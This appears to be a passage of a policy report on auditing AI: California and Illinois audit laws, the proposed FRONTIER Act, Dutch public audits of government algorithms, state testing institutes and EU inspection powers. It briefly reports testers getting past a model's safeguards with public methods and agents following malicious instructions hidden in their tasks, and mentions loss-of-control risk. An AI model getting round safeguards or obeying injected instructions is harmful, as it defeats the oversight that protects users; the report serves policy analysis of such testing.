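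The agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organisation" (IVO). Applicants will have to describe their qualifications, tests and methods, and the agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking into account faults such as false statements, poor records and weak cybersecurity. It will convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to advise on standards.

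No company has to hire an IVO. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and presents it as a response to federal inaction in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A company might still want an audit in case someone sues it, because the final law makes an audit under an identified standard relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a case about harm. This is much weaker than the legal presumption in the early version.

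AB 1405, signed the same day, is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit in California without registering with the agency. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines a covered audit as one of the controls or processes that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must disclose the standards they use and explain any claims that their methods are accurate. Their reports must list whatever they could not examine, and they must keep the supporting evidence for ten years. An investigator would therefore have more evidence to examine than under Illinois's no-notes rule.

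To keep auditors independent, the law also bars a registered auditor from auditing a system that it helped to design or operate, and from assigning anyone who had a significant role in the audited work at the client within the past 12 months. Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply to the client soon after signing a favourable report.

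The agency registers auditors without testing their competence. It publishes what they say about themselves, with a notice that the state does not endorse them. It may investigate when someone reports misconduct, and it can remove an auditor after giving notice and a chance to correct the fault. New York's experience suggests that an agency may learn little if it waits for complaints. The people who might complain in California are better informed, however, because they include the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. The agency refers reports about licensed accountants to the state accountancy board, so the two bodies could judge similar work differently.

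The registry could be expensive for a small profession. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but it might force a small non-profit to close. The law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the programme but does not require them to cover all of it, so the state could pay part of the cost.

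For now, most audits that the registry covers will be voluntary. California's legislature removed the audit requirements from its 2025 laws on frontier developers and on companion chatbots before passing them. In July 2026, it was still considering two bills that would require yearly audits of companion chatbots and have the Attorney General set professional standards for the auditors.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tiers

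Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. Its lower tier covers companies that spend heavily on AI before they earn much. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on AI and earned $100 million over three years would need a yearly audit under section 4, but its revenue would be too low for Illinois's law to apply.

Section 4 closely follows Illinois's audit rules. An unlicensed third party would check whether the developer has kept to its own framework, and the report would have almost the same contents. Unlike in Illinois, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a developer could not pass merely by promising little. The penalties would also be much larger, at up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A developer 30 days past its audit deadline could owe $30 million,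 whereas Illinois could fine it at most $1 million for a first offence.

Developers in the upper tier, called "very large", would still need the section 4 audit, but section 5 would also require them to retain a licensed IVO to judge whether their precautions are good enough. If a developer's framework promised to test each model with 100 questions about biological weapons, a section 4 auditor would check that the company asked all 100, while an IVO could conclude that 100 questions are too few.

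The IVO sends each report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to a draft that officials never see. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will make the recommended corrections, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Under the bill, later regulations will determine when a correction is compulsory. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

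Section 5 also contains a form of continuous auditing. The IVO monitors the developer between reports and must issue a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that new information or a change to a model invalidates an earlier favourable finding. The Under Secretary can order extra assessments to reproduce a finding, much like the backchecks in Gujarat. However, the bill sets no frequency for these assessments, and the developer would still choose and pay its IVO.

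The standard that IVOs must apply is open to wide interpretation. A developer meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of each. If an IVO values a model's benefits at $50 billion and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 2%, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model passes. A second IVO that agrees on the benefits but puts the chance at 6% would calculate an expected loss of $60 billion and fail the model. The bill does not prescribe this calculation, but any comparison of benefits and risks would depend on similar guesses, and a developer could look for an IVO whose guesses favor its model.

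The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

### How a verifier would lose its licence

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence on finding any of the following:

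- The plan is materially misleading or inaccurate.
- The IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously weakens its work.
- A change compromises its independence from the AI industry.
- Models that it verified fail to meet the standard for catastrophic risk.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It has failed to carry out its duties under section 5.

The fourth ground is based on the IVO's results, as in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. An IVO can keep its licence if it reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer ignored. This protects honest verifiers from stubborn clients, but it also encourages them to recommend every correction they can think of, which could make the important ones easy to miss.

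Losing its licence would be an IVO's main penalty for bad work, because the bill would shield IVOs from most lawsuits. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury resulting from wilful misconduct. Brundage and colleagues wanted protection for auditors who follow best practice, but this immunity would also cover negligent IVOs.

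### From the June draft to the July bill

In June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required large frontier developers to retain a licensed IVO every six months to verify that they complied with the law and assess whether their precautions were adequate.

The July bill separates those two tasks. It makes the compliance audit yearly and no longer requires a licensed auditor for it. Only the very largest developers would still need six-monthly reports from a licensed IVO. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules, and these developers would have a year from the first licence to retain an IVO, so the requirement might not take effect until more than 18 months after enactment.

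The House referred the bill to committee, and it is not law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

If a federal law passes, Illinois can avoid duplicate audits. State officials can designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter requirements, including independent audits, and a developer can then comply with Illinois's law by following the federal one.

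### Studies, pilots and evaluators inside laboratories

Other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia's HB 797 provides for a study. TechNet points to an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. News reports in December 2026 described a further proposal in California, the Assure Act, which is not yet law.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for more than any of these states requires. In a June 2026 essay, he compared AI models to aircraft and argued that a qualified third party should test the most powerful ones for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also argued that the government should be able to block the release of a model that fails. This was a change from 2024, when Anthropic expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but wanted to work out the standards by trial first.

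In November Amodei outlined legislation that would also place evaluators inside AI laboratories. An evaluator who works at the company every day could see managers override a safety test as it happens, a decision that a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct from records. However, the bills that rely on outside auditors have no rules to protect the independence of evaluators who work alongside the people they review.

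### Who supports the new laws

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported Illinois's SB 315. They may believe that audits make AI safer, but the law is also fairly easy for them to comply with, because they choose the auditor, write the framework that the auditor applies, and can afford the fee more easily than smaller rivals.

The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, opposed California's SB 813 even after the August amendments clarified that audits were voluntary. It prefers that companies assess the likely effects of their own systems and run risk-management programmes. These methods are cheaper and already common, but they do not give outsiders independent evidence. It also complained that the bill did not require an IVO to have experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. The signed law does not set these requirements either, but leaves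 them to the Government Operations Agency.

TechNet argued that different state rules would force developers to follow conflicting versions of "best practice". This is a real problem for a company that sells the same model everywhere. Illinois has tried to reduce it through its federal substitute, and California has tried by telling the agency to align with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable.

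Fathom sponsored SB 813, and other supporters of the Californian bills included the Omidyar Network and the Alliance for Secure AI. The Alliance favoured a standing commission because technical rules written into a statute might be out of date before they took effect. The final law omits that commission but still requires the agency to review its criteria regularly. Eticas also registered its support, and audit firms like it stand to gain customers.

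The Center for Democracy and Technology is more guarded in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend and that people disagree about which risks matter most.

### Whether audits are arriving before auditors

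The Business Software Alliance called SB 813 premature. It argued that legislators should decide which uses of AI need outside verification and what an audit should examine before creating official auditors. Otherwise, it said, the state may favour immature methods, and customers and courts may trust a designation that means little.

This objection applies more strongly to Illinois than to California, because Illinois's audits are compulsory. Auditors there must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few generally accepted practices. California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement takes effect, and California's registry may open a year later. The first Illinois auditors will therefore get little help from either when they start work.

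Defenders of early mandates reply that few people will train as AI auditors, and few organisations will write detailed standards, until someone has to buy audits. In 2024 Anthropic made a related argument, that the way to learn what a testing regime should look like is to build a prototype and study the results. California's history gives some support to the case for early mandates. Industry groups there opposed an auditing bill partly because the profession barely existed, but the profession had little reason to grow without required audits.

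Earlier mandates show that demand for audits produces auditors faster than it produces good standards. New York's hiring law and the EU's platform rules both attracted auditors before there were agreed measures of success, and the EU's deadline for high-risk AI did not get the standards finished on time.

The objection is weaker for compliance audits than for judgements about safety, because auditors already know how to compare a company's conduct with its written policy by reading records and interviewing staff. Compliance audits would also need few people. If Illinois covered ten developers and each audit took six people four months, the work would take 240 person-months a year, or 20 people working full time. Qualified people are scarce, but 18 months is a reasonable time to find that many.

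Judging whether a developer's precautions are adequate is much harder, because experts disagree on the tests and on how much risk to accept. It therefore makes sense that, under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's duty to hire an IVO would begin only after the government has approved one. Congress's audit office would report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

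But licensing a single IVO with spare capacity would start the one-year period for every very large developer. If no second IVO qualified within that year, all of them would have to hire the same one. Legislators could avoid this by starting the duty only when several independent IVOs have room for new clients. They would also need a final deadline, because a shortage of auditors could otherwise postpone the audits indefinitely.

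## Governments that audit AI themselves

A government that doubts whether private auditors are independent or numerous enough can use its own. National audit offices already examine the algorithms that governments use, state institutes test frontier models, and some regulators can inspect AI companies without being invited.

### Public auditors and government algorithms

A supreme audit institution is the public body that audits a country's government. It checks whether ministries spend money lawfully and whether their policies work. It usually reports to parliament, and ministries can't switch to another auditor if they dislike its findings.

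The audit offices of Norway, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom wrote a white paper on auditing machine learning because public auditors had little guidance, according to INTOSAI Journal's *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*. The white paper draws on their pilot audits and their experience with ordinary software projects, according to the Bundesrechnungshof's *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*. Its catalogue lists topics to audit, the risks behind them and ways to test for each. An accompanying spreadsheet is a checklist for the different parts of the audit. Auditors need some knowledge of statistics to use it, but not expertise in machine learning.

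Britain's National Audit Office helped to write the paper before its auditors had much need for it. Its *How to audit artificial intelligence models* reports that they rarely came across machine learning in government decisions but expected to see more.

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had to write its own criteria in 2021 because the government had no basic requirements for algorithms. Its framework covers governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management. Ethical principles such as fairness apply across all four. Auditors judge how well the organisation has limited each risk.

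### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit applied this framework to nine government algorithms. It looked for algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems, and it wanted a mix of fields and technologies. *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports the results.

| What the algorithm does | Who uses it | Met the requirements? | Main problem |
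|---|---|---|---|
| Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Driver testing office | Yes | None |
| Matches traffic fines to number plates | Fine collection agency | Yes | None |
| Flags welfare payments for checking | Benefits Intelligence Agency | Yes | None |
| Predicts where and when crime is likely | Police | No | No check for bias |
| Assesses passport photographs | National Office for Identity Data | No | The office could not verify that the software worked |
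| Finds migrants who are already registered | Migration directorate | No | No agreement with the supplier on who was responsible for what |
| Assesses claims for pandemic business support | Enterprise Agency | No | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses claims for housing benefit | Benefits department | No | Weak IT controls |
| Assesses claims for state pensions | Social Insurance Bank | No | Weak IT controls |

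Because the Court deliberately chose risky cases, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full report, warns against applying the results to the whole government.

Most of the faults had little to do with opaque technology. Seven of the nine algorithms were simple, such as decision trees and programs that compare two databases, and only the police and passport systems were technically complex. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data, a fault an auditor can find without understanding neural networks.

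The state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The Court found the reactions of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", because they seemed to conflict with the state secretary's intentions. It could only ask the responsible minister to intervene, because its recommendations are not binding.

Switching off a faulty algorithm can also do harm. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

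### Audits since 2024

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit later asked 70 government organisations what AI they used. They reported 433 systems and had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, appeared in the public register of algorithms. The Court also warned that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

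The Court can examine few of these systems itself. Szabó (2025), in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, told parliament that the Court's yearly audit covers three algorithms. At that rate, auditing 433 systems would take 144 years, or almost 90 without the 167 that were still experimental. The Court's audits can therefore set an example and deter carelessness, but most organisations will have to audit themselves.

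One of the systems it examined for its May 2026 reports was iTrechter, which the police use to pick out suspicious vehicles. Cameras scan every passing car, an algorithm compares the data with a profile, and officers decide whether to stop the vehicle. The auditors checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. For example, a public prosecutor has to approve each profile, and the police may not use it for more than a year.

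The remaining faults were serious. Algemene Rekenkamer's *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* found that the police had never carried out the data protection assessment required by law. The software was so old that it could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning for five years to replace it.

A parliamentary committee then sent the auditors written questions. In their replies, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), the auditors added that the police had not explicitly justified the need for personal data in about half of the profiles examined. The police had also done nothing to limit indirect discrimination, which outside auditors had found at the student-grant agency DUO. If a private auditor had given these answers, its client could have kept them confidential.

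Other Dutch audits in 2026 found similar weaknesses. The Court called for improvements to an algorithm that Customs uses to check exports (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, 2026). In February, justice ministry inspectors reported errors in the algorithms that the probation service uses to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime (Dutch News, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). The next day Struijs, a member of parliament, asked how long the government had known about the errors and why nobody had stopped using the algorithms sooner (*Vragen van het lid Struijs*, 2026).

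The American tax agency has a similar backlog. Cohn (2026) reported in September, in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, that the agency uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

### A question guide for public auditors

*Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms* (Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe, 2025) proposes a procedure that any supreme audit institution could use. The auditors first establish the audit's purpose and scope, including whether the agency built or bought the system. They then determine the system's risk category. Reviewing documents may be enough for a low-risk system, but auditors must test the model itself if the system is high-risk.

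If the agency bought the system, the auditors ask for:

- the supplier's technical documentation and its quality management system
- figures on accuracy, robustness and safety
- access to the agency's data and the supplier's
- the requirements that the agency set when it bought the system, and the tests it ran before accepting it

A performance audit has 33 questions, on subjects from data quality to human oversight. A legal compliance audit adds eight more, on fundamental rights and technical standards. The auditors score each area from 1 ("critical") to 5 ("excellent"). The guide does not define what separates a 3 from a 4, so two teams could give the same system different scores. For language models, the guide adopts the three linked audits proposed by Mökander and colleagues.

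Brand and colleagues tried the guide on a Dutch system that supports decisions on short-stay visas, using only public information. They found no details of its training data or of any tests for bias, and concluded that a formal risk assessment was missing. But they never contacted the foreign ministry, and the public register is written for citizens, so the ministry may have done the assessment without publishing it. The trial therefore shows which questions an auditor would ask, but it doesn't show how well the guide finds faults.

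The guide also leaves the wider IT system to other audits. In the Dutch review, that was where many of the problems were.

### State institutes that test frontier models

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examine what the most capable models can do. The British institute is part of the science ministry, and CAISI is part of NIST, the American standards agency. Each government announced its institute in November 2023 as an AI safety institute and renamed it in 2025.

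Government institutes' access to unreleased models has depended on agreements with developers. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test major models before and after release. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch and published the results. They examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and found that publicly known methods could routinely get past its safeguards.

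Some developers have since allowed more than ordinary queries. In 2025 OpenAI gave the British institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, and let it read the reasoning of the software that monitors for misuse. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. This is good evidence that state testers can find real faults, but weaker evidence that they can do so at companies that expect an unfavourable result, because those companies can refuse, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

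A state institute can test a model without the developer's permission if anyone can download its weights. In September 2025 CAISI used its own servers to test several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. The American government wants its companies to beat Chinese ones, which is a reason to check the comparison. Other researchers can repeat the DeepSeek tests because the weights are public.

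The institutes publish some of their findings in research papers and reports on named models, and they have released software for running tests. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) instead described progress across many models, which helps a legislator more than a customer choosing between two products. The institutes have to withhold details of how to make a model help with a biological weapon.

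A model test is only part of an audit. If an institute finds that a model can plan a cyberattack when its safeguards are off, it has measured an ability. An auditor would also ask what limit the developer had set, who approved the release and whether someone could steal the weights. The British institute has said that it does not intend to declare any system safe through its tests. It would need criteria for the whole organisation and access to records and staff to give assurance about a company.

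### European regulators with powers to inspect

The Digital Services Act lets the European Commission order a large platform to hand over documents, explain its algorithms and give access to its databases. The Commission can also inspect the company's premises. A platform that breaks the Act risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency opened in Seville in 2023 as part of the European Commission's research centre and supplies technical expertise. Its staff can analyse a recommendation algorithm, but the Commission decides what to investigate and whether to impose fines.

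In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to supply internal documents about its recommendation algorithm, keep records of future changes and give access to some of its programming interfaces. A year later it widened the investigation to cover X's planned switch to an algorithm based on its AI model, Grok. In December 2025 the Commission separately fined X for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor database of advertisements and obstacles for researchers. It could establish these problems largely from outside the company, so the fine is little evidence of what inspecting an algorithm can achieve.

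The AI Office, another part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. It can request documents under Article 91. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if it suspects a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model using a programming interface, the source code or other means. It may appoint independent experts to do this. Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

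These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, so by early December the AI Office had held them for four months, about as long as one thorough audit might take. The powers go well beyond those of the British and American institutes. However, the AI Office starts an evaluation under Article 92 because of a doubt about a particular model, and the Act does not require it to audit every developer regularly.

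### Proposals for compulsory federal testing

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory tests of AI systems in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The Department of Energy would run the tests, starting within 90 days of enactment. The department has some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and long experience with secret research.

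The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to provide code, training data, model weights and other material on request. Government testers would attack the models and look for risks such as loss of control, and could bring in outside assessors. A developer that refused to take part, or released a model without complying, would owe at least $1 million a day.

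The ban on release would apply only to developers that don't cooperate, so a company could submit a dangerous model, receive a bad report and still release it. The department would use the results to write a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year. The plan would cover standards and licences, and also "potential nationalization" if the tests suggested that superintelligence was likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

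Dario Amodei's June 2026 proposal, modelled on aircraft regulation, would let third parties do the tests, so the government would need fewer testers of its own. The government could still block a model that failed, so someone would have to define failure, which the Hawley-Blumenthal bill puts off. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because an airliner changes little between flights, while a developer may update a model several times a month.

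Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, warned that tests before release are important but "not enough", because they cannot reveal every risk. He also wants developers to report harmful incidents after release. The bill provides for yearly updates to Congress but no permanent system for reporting incidents. As under the FRONTIER Act, only Congress could extend the rules to models trained with less computing power, though the Energy Secretary could propose the change.

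### A central review of government AI

American agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, of which 445 were "high-impact". In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a way for courts to oversee such systems. Each agency would keep a file on every AI system it uses in its decisions, recording the system's purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. If an update in effect changed the rule that the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards.

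This gives agencies a reason to do audits, and one audit could support thousands of decisions. But a judge who sees the file only after someone sues may not be able to tell a careful audit from a superficial one. A central review office could check audits before a system affects anyone and hire specialists whom a small agency could not afford.

The office would need a large staff. If reviewing one high-impact system took four people three months, reviewing all 445 every year would take 445 people working full time. The office could reduce this number by reviewing a system only when it is new or has changed substantially, but agencies would then have a reason to describe their changes as small.

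Australia's government standard for AI, in its section *Enable AI auditing*, requires agencies to make their systems auditable from design to daily use. It suggests logging who changed a system, on whose authority and why. Such records would make each audit quicker. The standard also tells agencies to keep auditors free of conflicts of interest, but it does not create a central office to do the audits.

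### Public and private auditors compared

| | Public auditors | Private auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Do not need the auditee's business, but may belong to a government that uses or promotes AI | Usually depend on the auditee for fees and future work |
| Legal power | Can compel access where a law allows it | Rely on a contract, unless a law requires access |
| Pay | Civil service limits make it hard to compete with AI companies | Can pay more, if clients accept higher fees |
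| Speed | Often slow; the Commission's first fine against X took two years | Can start once they have a contract, but the client may rush them |
| Political pressure | Ministers can cut budgets or replace leaders | More distant, though governments may license them or be their clients |
| Secrecy | Often publish, but may classify security findings | Confidentiality agreements often prevent publication |

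Governments have some choice in how much they pay staff. The British institute has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far above most civil service salaries but still below what a leading AI company can offer.

Political independence varies with the type of public body. Members of the Dutch Court of Audit are protected by the constitution, which requires that they be appointed for life, although they retire at an age set by law. A new American testing agency would have less protection. Caputo explains that in June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies of this kind from dismissal by the president. A president who wanted a favoured company's model released could therefore replace an official who objected.

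Congress could instead give the work to its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and whom the president cannot dismiss. But Congress can remove the head, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The office could therefore examine a model and publish a damning report, but it could not block the release. The United States has to choose between a tester with enforcement powers whom the president can fire and a better-protected one who can only report.

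Governments also have their own interests in AI. A state that buys a developer's models for its army, or hopes the developer will invest in the country, may not want a harsh audit of that company. Police forces and tax agencies may resist audits of their own systems. The Dutch reports suggest that a public auditor that reports to parliament, and whose members are secure in their posts, can criticise its government openly.

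Public and private auditors can work together. The AI Office can appoint outside experts while keeping the legal power to demand access, so a developer could not end the audit by cancelling a contract. Public auditors can also check whether a regulator does its job, as New York's State Comptroller did with New York City's law on hiring tools.
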